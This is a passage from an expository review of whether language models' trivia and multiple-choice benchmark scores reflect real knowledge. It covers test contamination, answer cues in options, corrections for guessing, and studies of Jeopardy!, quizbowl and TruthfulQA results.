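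*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching web-scale text for exact phrases, found several reasons why test questions appear in that text. Some questions came from the internet originally, some were borrowed by online quizzes, and others appear as examples in blogs and papers. TriviaQA is especially vulnerable to this because Joshi and colleagues collected its questions from quiz websites. In most of the contaminated cases the search found, the text contained both the question and the answer.

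*Excess Separability* (2026) also counts it as contamination when a model has read the document a question was based on, even if it hasn't seen the question itself. That makes sense for a reading test, but a trivia question is supposed to test whether someone has learned a fact, and people ordinarily learn facts by reading about them. *BenchMarker* (2026), which uses a language model to compare test questions with source texts, has the same problem. It has separate labels for a text that contains the question and answer, one that contains only the question, and one from which a reader could work out the answer. Any good encyclopedia would get the last label for a question about hygrometers.

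### Finding reworded questions

The usual filters look for matching strings of words. One common rule requires 13 consecutive words, but "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" has only six, so the rule would miss even an exact copy of the question. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model with public training data, handles short questions by comparing questions, answers and passages separately. The filter relies mainly on the question, and uses a matching answer or passage as extra evidence when the question is short or edited.

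Most such filters miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded test problems. They compared the texts' vectors, then had another language model check the closest matches. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76 per cent of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they applied AI developers' filters, none removed more than 6.5 per cent of these equivalents.

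Their broad definition of an equivalent includes any training problem whose solution would also solve the test problem. It fits programming better than trivia, where the answer to a question about one river seldom helps with a question about another.

Developers may not notice that reworded questions are raising a score. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the model's training data included German and English paraphrases of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The developers saw the GPQA score rise slowly during training, which looked just like real progress. Outsiders found the paraphrases only because the data was public.

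Most developers don't publish their training data. *Excess Separability* describes a test that can show without it whether a model was trained on a file of questions, provided that researchers can see the probability the model assigns to a text. They give the model the questions in their published order and in many shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, there is only a 1 in 100 chance that it assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random ones. The test can't detect questions that appeared in the training data separately or reworded.

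*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots.

Quiz collections can also repeat similar questions. *SimpleQA Verified* found that 119 of the original SimpleQA questions, or 2.7 per cent, asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The answers differ, so copying one wouldn't help with another, but a model that had read one good list of founding dates could do better on all of them. The researchers compared the questions by meaning and cut a partly cleaned set from 3,095 to 2,871, then removed others that shared too many words.

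### Opportunity and use

Overlap shows that a model could have repeated a stored answer, but it doesn't prove that the model did. By the calculation above, T5 would have scored about 17.5 instead of 35.4 on Natural Questions if it had done no better on repeated questions than on new questions with old answers. This difference of 18 points measures the effect of repetition only if the two groups were otherwise equally hard. That is doubtful, because people ask about famous facts more often, so repeated questions may be easier anyway.

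In larger bodies of text, overlap often has little relation to scores. *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions* (2024), a thesis that reviews earlier work, reports that removing overlapping questions from a test usually changed the score only slightly, and sometimes raised it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because those studies mostly looked for matching strings of words and would have left many reworded questions in the "clean" test. Noever and McKee accept that their model has probably memorised some old *Jeopardy!* clues, though it did almost as well on clues broadcast after its training.

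*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared models' accuracy on TriviaQA with how often their training text contained matching pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. Models with fewer than 410 million parameters scored close to zero however many matches there were. Larger models did better on questions with more matches. They may have memorised the matching passages, but the researchers point out that more text on a subject also helps a model to generalise.

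A direct test is to train a model on some of the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Even when reworded problems made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, accuracy on problems the model hadn't seen rose by 10 or 11 points. The model had evidently learned how to do that kind of problem, not just the answers. The same experiment would be easier to interpret with trivia, because learning what a hygrometer measures doesn't help a model name the river that runs through Norwich. If accuracy rose only on the repeated questions, the model would have been using stored answers.

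## What multiple-choice options give away

A person or model that hasn't memorized the answer to a multiple-choice question can still find it among the options. With four options, a guesser needs only 2 bits of information, compared with 14.6 for an open quizbowl question. The options help less when the question has already narrowed the possible answers. If it asks for a planet, four options only cut the candidates from eight to four, which is worth one bit.

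Differences between the options can also hint at the answer. The right one may be the longest, the most famous or the only one of its kind, and a guesser who notices this will be right more than a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

### Test-wiseness

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber trace the multiple-choice format to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The format spread because people, and later machines, could mark it quickly. Educational researchers have studied test-wiseness, the skill of exploiting a test's format, since at least 1965, when Jason Millman and colleagues published an analysis of it.

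Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, mention two common strategies: crossing out absurd options and choosing an "umbrella term" that covers every option one knows to be right. A student who knows that copper and iron both conduct electricity, and sees "copper", "iron", "metals" and "glass", will choose "metals".

Teachers have rules for writing questions that resist such strategies. A widely used list from 2006 has 19 of them, including that wrong options should be plausible and every option should fit the question's grammar. If a question ends with "is an" and only one option starts with a vowel, a test-taker can pick it without knowing the subject. By the list's standards, a question that breaks two or more rules is unacceptable.

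*BenchMarker* had language models apply the rules to 12 question sets that researchers use to test AI. In seven of them, more than 90 per cent of the questions appeared to break at least two rules. Sets taken from student exams had far fewer flaws than those written by crowdworkers or programs. Not all flaws help a guesser. Ten models averaged 75 per cent correct on questions with two or more flaws and 83 per cent on the rest, probably because many of the flaws make a question unclear.

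### The option with the most text about it

A quiz setter tends to ask about well-known things, so the best-known option might be a good guess. Zotos and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their program searches Wikipedia for the options alone, such as "Paris Tallinn Antananarivo", and retrieves the five passages closest in meaning. The search leaves out the question because a word like "France" would bring in more passages about Paris. The program then assigns each passage to the option it most resembles. If it assigns three of the five to Paris, Paris has a prevalence of 60 per cent.

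They used factual questions from two university courses and from SciQ, a public collection of school science questions.

| Question set | Questions | Options | Random guess | Most prevalent option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 319 | 3 | 33.3% | 34.2% |
| Biopsychology | 278 | 4 | 25.0% | 30.9% |
| Immunopharmacology | 489 | 4 | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| SciQ | 939 | 4 | 25.0% | 34.0% |

The gain was largest on SciQ, where mostly non-expert crowdworkers wrote the wrong options, sometimes with suggestions from a program. Zotos and colleagues also had language models write new wrong options for SciQ. The most prevalent option was right 39 per cent of the time with options from the largest Qwen model they used, but only 19.4 per cent of the time, worse than chance, with options from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

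This cue may not help people. Zotos and colleagues showed 106 adults the options alone and asked which term most people would recognise. In most question sets, the participants did not pick the right answer more often than the wrong ones, and in some sets they favoured terms that were less prevalent in Wikipedia. Students also did not find the university questions easier when the right answer was prevalent. One reason may be that people seldom write down what everyone knows. For example, "green banana" is far more common in books than "yellow banana".

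Even when the options are closely related, a program can gain a lot by choosing the one that is written about most. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules out its use, and supplied a list of diseases from the right family. The lists had a median of 14 diseases and an average of about 2.5 correct answers. The language model Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct answer 35.9 per cent of the time. Ignoring the drug and always choosing the listed disease with the most medical abstracts worked 46.8 per cent of the time.

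### Hiding the question

Giving a model the options without the question measures all of these cues together, and the resulting score is called a partial-input baseline. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday scene continues. The models saw a few solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, they did better than always picking the most common correct letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 scored 58.5 per cent, 33 percentage points above that strategy.

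One possible explanation was that the models had memorised the answers. To test this, the researchers gave them each question with the right answer printed beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. They also tried blank options and no options at all. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This makes it unlikely that they had memorised the letters, but the tests would not detect a model that remembered only the wording of the right answer.

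Next, the researchers checked whether single options looked right or wrong by themselves. They showed a model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. If the model accepted the right answer and one wrong one, it got half a point, since it would have had to guess between the two. If it rejected all four, it got a quarter of a point. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of their success came from comparing the options. For example, an even number stands out when the other three options are odd, but not when it is shown alone.

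On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better when given one option at a time. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so an option's style alone may reveal whether it is right.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most a program could infer about the right answer from the options alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new option lists.

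| Test | Random guess | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four. The extra options reduce a random guesser's score from 25 to 10 per cent, but the trained model did slightly better with ten. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the right ones in some way that a program can learn. *BenchMarker* also found implausible wrong options in 17 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7 per cent in MMLU, and options marked wrong that are actually right in 22 per cent, compared with 10. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change".

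GoldenSwag is a repaired version of HellaSwag, and models scored lower on it when given only the options. But after training, Chandak and colleagues' model scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag this way, compared with 87 per cent on HellaSwag.

These scores show how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro's options with the training and 23 per cent without it. A model that can see the question may also ignore the cues, because the question is a better guide to the answer.

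### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja showed that two simple rules were enough to answer much of the test's multiple-choice version with the questions hidden.

The first rule is to discard any option that would make another option right as well. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. The second rule is to pick the odd one out, because several wrong options often repeat the same misconception in different words.

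Turner and Kurzeja estimated from 256 questions that a guesser who applied whichever rule left fewer options would score up to 79.6 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for random guessing. When they had a language model apply the rules without seeing the questions, it scored 66.6 per cent.

TruthfulQA's creators replied with a version that has only one wrong option per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), they report that models performed very similarly on the two versions and conclude that past results are probably valid. They reason that capable models would have scored higher on the old version if its extra options had given the answer away, but nearly all scored higher on the new one.

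That comparison is weaker than it looks, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest at random would score 75 per cent with two options and 60 per cent with five. If choosing the odd one out doubled its success on the questions it couldn't answer, its score on the old version would rise to 70 per cent, still below 75. So models could have used the cue heavily and still done better on the new version. Evans and colleagues do recommend the new version, in case future models exploit the old one.

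The new version has cues too. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 83 per cent on it without seeing the questions. Some of the cues are in the wording. *Judging by the Cover*, an online audit of TruthfulQA, found that 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 per cent of false ones. If the two answers to a question vary independently, only the true one will open with a negation in 0.25 × 0.94 = 23.5 per cent of pairs, and only the false one in 0.06 × 0.75 = 4.5 per cent. Choosing the negation when just one answer has it, and guessing at random in the other 72 per cent of pairs, would then score 23.5 + 72 ÷ 2 = 59.5 per cent. To score 83 per cent, the trained model must have used much more than opening negations.

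### Guessing the hidden question

Suppose the options are a styrofoam plate, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who hasn't seen the question could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. The second reason requires some knowledge of recycling, which the question was meant to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that models often take the second route, so a high choices-only score doesn't by itself mean that a test is faulty. They gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC. Reasoning step by step before answering raised the choices-only score in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

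The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models had written before answering ARC questions. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what several options had in common or guessed what the question was. Shallow cues were more common in explanations that led to wrong answers.

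When a model guessed the question and picked the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83 per cent of the time on ARC and 77 per cent on MMLU, compared with 9 and 13 per cent when it picked a wrong option. In the 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues, LLaMA-2's guesses had matched the real question in 42 per cent of 43 comparable correct answers on ARC.

The gap between 83 and 9 per cent has more than one possible explanation. A model may first choose an option because it stands out, then invent a question to suit it. If that option happens to be right, the invented question has the same answer as the real one and is more likely to resemble it. Some models may also have seen the questions in training, as the researchers acknowledge. A written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, although the explanations in this study passed several standard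 checks. In one, they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

Changing the options is a better way to test whether a model relies on a particular cue. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the right answer, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

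*BenchMarker* applies the same argument to whole collections of questions. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, pick the right option without seeing the question, and the question they infer from the options doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83 to 6 per cent.

The reduction is misleading for TruthfulQA because its options often repeat the question. For example, every answer about "Puff the Magic Dragon" names the song. Anyone can work out what the question was and still choose an answer by picking the odd one out. The rule works better for collections whose options are single words or short phrases, because inferring the question from those takes some knowledge.

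The shortcuts that remained under this rule seem to have made little difference to ordinary scores. When given the full questions, ten models averaged 77 per cent both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. Removing the questions with shortcuts left the models' ranking unchanged.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. The expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

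k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Rayeed and colleagues used it on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to choose the disease linked to a drug from five options. For facts that the drug's Wikipedia article didn't mention, the model was right 25.1 per cent of the time. A random guesser would be right 20 per cent of the time, so

k = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) ≈ 6.4 per cent

If the model guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the fact, about three-quarters of its right answers were therefore lucky guesses. But a model may pick well-known diseases more often, and these may be right more often than others. If 22 per cent of its guesses had been right instead of 20, the same accuracy would mean that it had learned only 4 per cent of the facts, and if 25.1 per cent had been right, it would mean that it had learned none.

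In general, if guesses succeed with probability g rather than c, the formula overestimates knowledge by

(1 − k)(g − c) / (1 − c)

Chandak and colleagues' trained model is an extreme case. It was never given the MMLU-Pro questions, so its score could not reflect knowledge of the answers, but the formula turns its accuracy of 41 per cent on ten options into (0.41 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 34 per cent "known". The formula can also subtract too much, because guessers may do worse than chance when wrong options repeat popular misconceptions.

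Replacing c with the choices-only score would overcorrect if models earn part of that score with knowledge, by ruling out false statements or working out the question from the options. The formula also doesn't account for partial knowledge. Someone who can always rule out two of four options, and then guesses, scores 50 per cent on average. The formula converts this to 33 per cent, as if the person knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. Deducting marks for wrong answers, as some examiners do, relies on the same assumption about random guessing.

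### Recognising and recalling

Even without such cues, recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems with and without options. The multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with the marks for written answers (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without options.

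In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) compared recall with recognition on one kind of trivia, who wrote a scientific paper. They gave GPT-4o the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them, then asked again with four lists of authors to choose from. The recall score is the number of names the model got right divided by the number of different names in its list and the true list combined. The recognition scores are corrected for guessing.

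| Citations of the paper | Recall | Recognition, random wrong authors | Recognition, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 65–128 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

For the least-cited papers, GPT-4o could name almost none of the authors but usually picked the right author list from the options. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. Psychologists have a similar account of human memory, in which recall requires finding a possible answer and then recognising it as correct, and multiple-choice options remove the first step.

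The options may also explain some of the gap. The wrong lists in the first version contain names drawn at random from the same field. Real co-authors often work in the same country and on the same topic, and may have published together before. A model could therefore pick the list whose names belong together without knowing anything about the paper.

Zhong and colleagues made the wrong author lists harder to tell from the true one in two ways. When they replaced one author on the true list with someone from the same field, recognition of the least-cited papers hardly changed, at 78.2 per cent. It fell to 52.8 per cent when the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author.

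Both versions can introduce a new cue. Suppose the options are Smith, Jones and Lee; Smith, Jones and Park; Smith, Brown and Lee; and Clark, Jones and Lee. The first list shares two names with each of the others, while the others share only one name with one another. A test-wise reader can tell that the other three are altered copies of the first, even without knowing the paper. The cue disappears if every wrong list replaces the same author. In the collaborator version, it occurs only for papers with at least three authors. Testing the model on the lists without the titles would indicate how much of the 52.8 per cent depends on knowing about the paper.

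### Questions about hazardous knowledge

The difference between knowing and guessing matters when a test is supposed to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions, for this purpose. The questions are harmless, but they stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on them.

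The table shows that if a model picked the longest option whenever it didn't know the answer, 46 per cent of those guesses would be right.

| Share of answers known | Score | After the correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46% | 28% |
| 20% | 57% | 42% |
| 50% | 73% | 64% |
| 80% | 89% | 86% |

The correction is nearly right for a model that can answer most of the questions without guessing. It is least accurate for a model that has to guess every answer, which is the most important case for the test to identify.

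To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions and removed every question that all three answered correctly. This removed 405 questions, or 32 per cent, and left 868. If the three models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or 20 in the whole set, so luck explains few of the removals. They also built a set of 1,076 questions on which the model being tested rates each option separately, with an adjustment for length, so that it cannot compare them.

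The filter probably removed some sound questions, because the three models may have used knowledge of biology to infer what a few of the questions were. It may also have missed some cues. GoldenSwag's options seemed harder to guess from until Chandak and colleagues trained a model on them.

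## How much of today's quiz scores is knowledge

A language model's score of 95 per cent on a quiz may reflect knowledge of the answers, or great skill at reaching them in other ways.

Sceptics argue that models can score well by guessing because quizzes are predictable. Setters often reuse the same answers, words that name the type of answer rule out most alternatives, and a phrase like "Norwegian playwright" rules out most of the rest. The training data of a model trained on much of the web contains these pairings of clue and answer far more often than any contestant will have seen them. Older models such as BERT and T5 clearly depended on common answers and repeated questions, and newer ones may do the same with a much larger stock of associations.

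The opposite view is based on how few mistakes the best models make. Someone who guesses from cues will say Ibsen when the answer is his rival Strindberg, and New Orleans when it is Baton Rouge. A model that misses only one question in twenty can't be making such mistakes often. Cues also have to be learned, since *Cup of Gold* suggests John Steinbeck only to someone who has learned that the two are linked, which is itself a fact about Steinbeck. On this view, a large enough stock of reliable associations is a kind of knowledge.

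### Half a million *Jeopardy!* clues

Noever and McKee ran the largest test of this kind. They gave 529,939 clues, from all 41 seasons between 1984 and 2025, to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that fits in a 9 GB file. The model couldn't look anything up and had to answer every clue. A program accepted an answer if it matched the official one exactly or very closely. The run took 4.6 hours on one workstation, and the model got 67.0 per cent right.

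| Clues | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Science | 88% |
| Places | 87% |
| Wordplay | 58% |
| Low dollar value | 71% |
| Medium dollar value | 66% |
| High dollar value | 64% |
| Daily Doubles | 67% |
| Final Jeopardy | 48% |

The clue types are approximate, because a program assigned them by looking for certain patterns in the wording, but some of the differences between them are still relevant to the two views. In a smaller sample, the same model got 86 per cent of clues about places right but only 67 per cent of those about people. The sceptic would expect this gap, since quizzes draw on fewer places than people and places are the most common answers.

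The results by dollar value fit the sceptical view less well. Gozlan found that the most common answers tend to belong to low-value clues, so a model that relied heavily on those answers should do much worse as the values rise. This model's score fell by only seven points. Noever and McKee think that people find high-value clues hard mainly because of their convoluted phrasing, which current models handle easily. Wordplay clues are different because their answers depend on letters and sounds.

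Noever and McKee also gave 1,384 clues to five open models, this time using a language model to accept correct answers that the matching program had rejected. The scores ranged from 58.2 per cent for Phi-3-14B to 73.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Phi-3-14B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 71.5. They attribute Phi-3-14B's low score to training that favoured reasoning and code over general facts. If they are right, a model needs to have learned about the answer as well as be able to interpret the clue.

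In its televised contest against two champions, IBM's Watson had the right answer to 75.4 per cent of all the clues and to 94.1 per cent of those it was confident enough to attempt, according to O'Leary's *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT*. If both figures cover the same clues, Watson attempted at most 80 per cent of them (0.754 ÷ 0.941). Only the 75.4 per cent is comparable with the 67.0 per cent scored by a model that had to answer everything. O'Leary also found that the chatbots of 2023 were about as accurate as Watson was on its high-confidence clues.

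Noever and McKee also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, on two random samples of 300 clues. It scored 96 per cent on clues from the whole collection and 95 per cent on recent ones. Both scores are higher than Watson's 94.1 per cent, even though Opus had to answer every clue, but Noever and McKee describe them as just under Watson's.

### Clues from after the training

Noever and McKee used recent clues to test whether the models were repeating clues they had read. For Qwen2.5-14B, which came out in 2024, they used 8,950 clues broadcast in 2025. It got 65 per cent of them right, two points less than on the whole collection. The margin of error with this many clues is about one point, so there probably was a small drop. But if the model had depended mainly on memorised clues, its score would have fallen much further.

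They also argue that a model that had memorised clues would do best on the oldest ones, which have been online longest, and that this didn't happen. But some of the models did slightly better on older clues. The difference is small, and it could also arise because the web has more text about older subjects.

The recent clues don't provide the same evidence about Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the model's training data. The 8,950 clues would fill about 147 games, roughly the number of weekday episodes between New Year and late July 2025. The Jeopardy! Fan (2025) dates the 226th game of season 41, the last season in the collection, to 21 July. All the "new" clues were therefore broadcast months before that cutoff, and fans publish transcripts online. Opus may have been trained on some of these transcripts, so its 95 per cent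 score doesn't show how well it answers unseen clues. Each sample has only 300 clues, so the one-point difference between Opus's scores could also be chance.

Even a clue that is new to Qwen may have an answer that has come up before. Anyone who had studied earlier clues would have answered Hannibal to a 2025 clue about "this Carthaginian general". Noever and McKee don't separate later clues with old answers from those with new ones, so very different models could get the same score. Suppose that 80 per cent of the later clues have old answers. A model that gets 65 per cent of both kinds right would score 65, as would one that gets 75 per cent of the old answers and only 25 per cent of the new ones (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65). The second model would depend much more on what setters usually ask. Lewis and colleagues separated old and new answers in older datasets and found large differences.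 The *Jeopardy!* archive would allow the same comparison.

### How good the guesses would have to be

The correction for guessing uses a model's score and its chance g of guessing right to estimate how many answers it knows. In multiple choice, the number of options suggests a value for g, but open-ended questions have no such starting point. The table shows how the estimate changes with g.

| Guesses that are right | Answers known if the score is 65% | Answers known if the score is 95% |
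|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 94% |
| 30% | 50% | 93% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% |
| 65% | 0% | 86% |

Always giving the most common *Jeopardy!* answer works for about one clue in a thousand. Associations and words that name the type of answer raise g, the share of unknown answers guessed correctly, but nobody has measured by how much. A score of 65 per cent could include many correct guesses. The last row of the table assumes that the smaller model knows none of the answers and guesses 65 per cent of them correctly. A larger model that guessed equally well would still need to know 86 per cent of the answers to score 95 per cent.

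A larger model probably also guesses better. But to score 95 per cent by guessing alone, it would need a g of 95 per cent, and general habits such as favouring famous people wouldn't be enough. It would need specific links between thousands of answers and their works, dates and discoveries, and to choose correctly when two famous people fit the question.

Simple word matching finds the answers to far fewer quiz questions than a large language model does. *Do great minds think alike?*, by Gor, Daumé and colleagues, compared about 70 computer systems on quizbowl questions. A program that matched the question's words against Wikipedia had the right article among its top ten for 47.9 per cent of the questions, and one that searched by meaning did so for 69.2 per cent. GPT-4o gave the right answer 96.2 per cent of the time, with only one attempt and no access to Wikipedia. The researchers warn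 that the questions had been public since 2011, so GPT-4o may have memorised some of them. Answers recalled this way would not be guesses, but they would be weak evidence of understanding.

A score near 95 per cent is therefore good evidence that a model has stored something about nearly every answer, though it may have stored only the link that the clue uses. GPT-5, for example, is less accurate on reversed questions, which shows that a model can use a fact in one direction but fail to use it in the other.

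### Facts that are hard to guess

Questions about rare facts test knowledge better because knowing setters' habits is little help in answering them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* contains 1,094 questions based on web pages that developers' quality filters usually discard. Many ask for details such as exact dates, prices or vote counts, which are hard to guess. The researchers looked for cases in which sources disagree. For example, some give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model gets full credit for giving both dates and partial credit for giving one. It fails if it gives neither or adds a wrong one.

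| Model | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. Opus 4.8 failed about as often as it had on *Jeopardy!*, which is hard to explain if it mainly relies on quizzes being predictable. The small models did far worse, so the questions are not easy for every model.

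The researchers wrote each question in two forms, one naming its subject and one describing it. For example, one question names Mother Teresa in the first form and describes her in the second as an Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight leading models, the share of complete answers differed between the two forms by less than one percentage point on average, so the models didn't depend on seeing the name.

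These facts may be less rare than the researchers intended. The researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, and Mother Teresa is well known. Accepting either of two answers also makes the test easier. On Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test, which left out easier questions, even the best model missed nearly a quarter of the questions.

Models also tend to recall these facts better when they appear more often in text. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, models failed less often when more web pages supported the more common account, and gave both answers more often when more pages supported the less common one. The pages came from a public collection, not the models' own training data, so the result is a correlation. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier research which similarly found that models are more likely to make things up about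 concepts that are rarer in training text. In its own tests, models behaved much the same way with concepts that don't exist as with rare ones.

### Questions that are hard for people or for models

A model that had learned from quizzes in the way people do should find the same questions hard. Gor and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

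P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

where s is the player's skill and d is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and if the skill is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent.

One number for skill can't describe a player who is good at history and bad at chemistry, so the researchers used five. Their model, CAIMIRA, estimates from a question's wording how much each skill matters to it. For example, one question asks which shapes are inscribed in conic sections in a theorem of Blaise Pascal's. The answer is hexagons. CAIMIRA gives a weight of 0.25 to scientific knowledge and 0.75 to "abductive recall", which means working out what an indirect clue refers to and then remembering its name. A player two units short in science but two units ahead in abductive recall would have an overall advantage of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, which gives a 73 per cent chance of answering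 correctly.

The researchers fitted this model to more than 300,000 responses from computer systems and 155 online players. Each question appeared in several versions, with one clue, two clues and so on.

| Answerer | Hardest indirect clues | Medium geography and politics | Medium science | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single player | 76.2% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| Group of 15 players | 85.2% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
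| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.5% | 99.0% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.3% | 94.1% | 96.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo answered nearly all questions about geography and politics correctly but missed half of the hardest indirect clues, which often describe a scene or a character without naming anyone. People's scores varied much less between types of question. GPT-4o did as well as a single player on the hardest group of questions, so this weakness was already shrinking in 2024.

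The comparison probably overstates how well people do relative to the models on that group of questions, most of which consist of a single clue. Players chose when to answer, while the models had to answer every version. If a player answered correctly after the third clue, the researchers also counted the later versions as correct but recorded nothing for the first two. If the answer was wrong, they counted the earlier versions as wrong too. Players therefore lost no credit by waiting for an easier clue.

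In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 3,968 questions from a Japanese quiz app. It got 95.0 per cent right, while the app's players got 41.6 per cent. The gap is hard to interpret because players race to answer, often before they have seen the whole question.

Whether the answer had its own Wikipedia article made more difference to GPT-4o's accuracy than to people's. GPT-4o got 96.6 per cent of questions right when the answer had an article and 87.3 per cent when it did not, while people got 41.9 and 40.5 per cent. The models did worse on questions with numerical answers than on most others, perhaps because questions such as how many US states have a coastline require counting. GPT-4o also sometimes failed on questions that most people found easy. One asked for a portable light whose name comes from an ancient Greek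 word for "torch". Of the human players, 67 per cent correctly answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch", a word in the question.

Sugiura and colleagues also showed GPT-4o only the beginning of each question, and it scored 76.0 per cent with the first half and 44.2 per cent with the first quarter. Even the first quarter may contain a decisive fact, so the correct answers it produced were not necessarily all guesses. Questions with numerical answers are a useful check, because their openings often identify the subject without revealing what is to be counted. On those, GPT-4o scored only 18.4 per cent with the first quarter and 92.2 per cent with the whole question.

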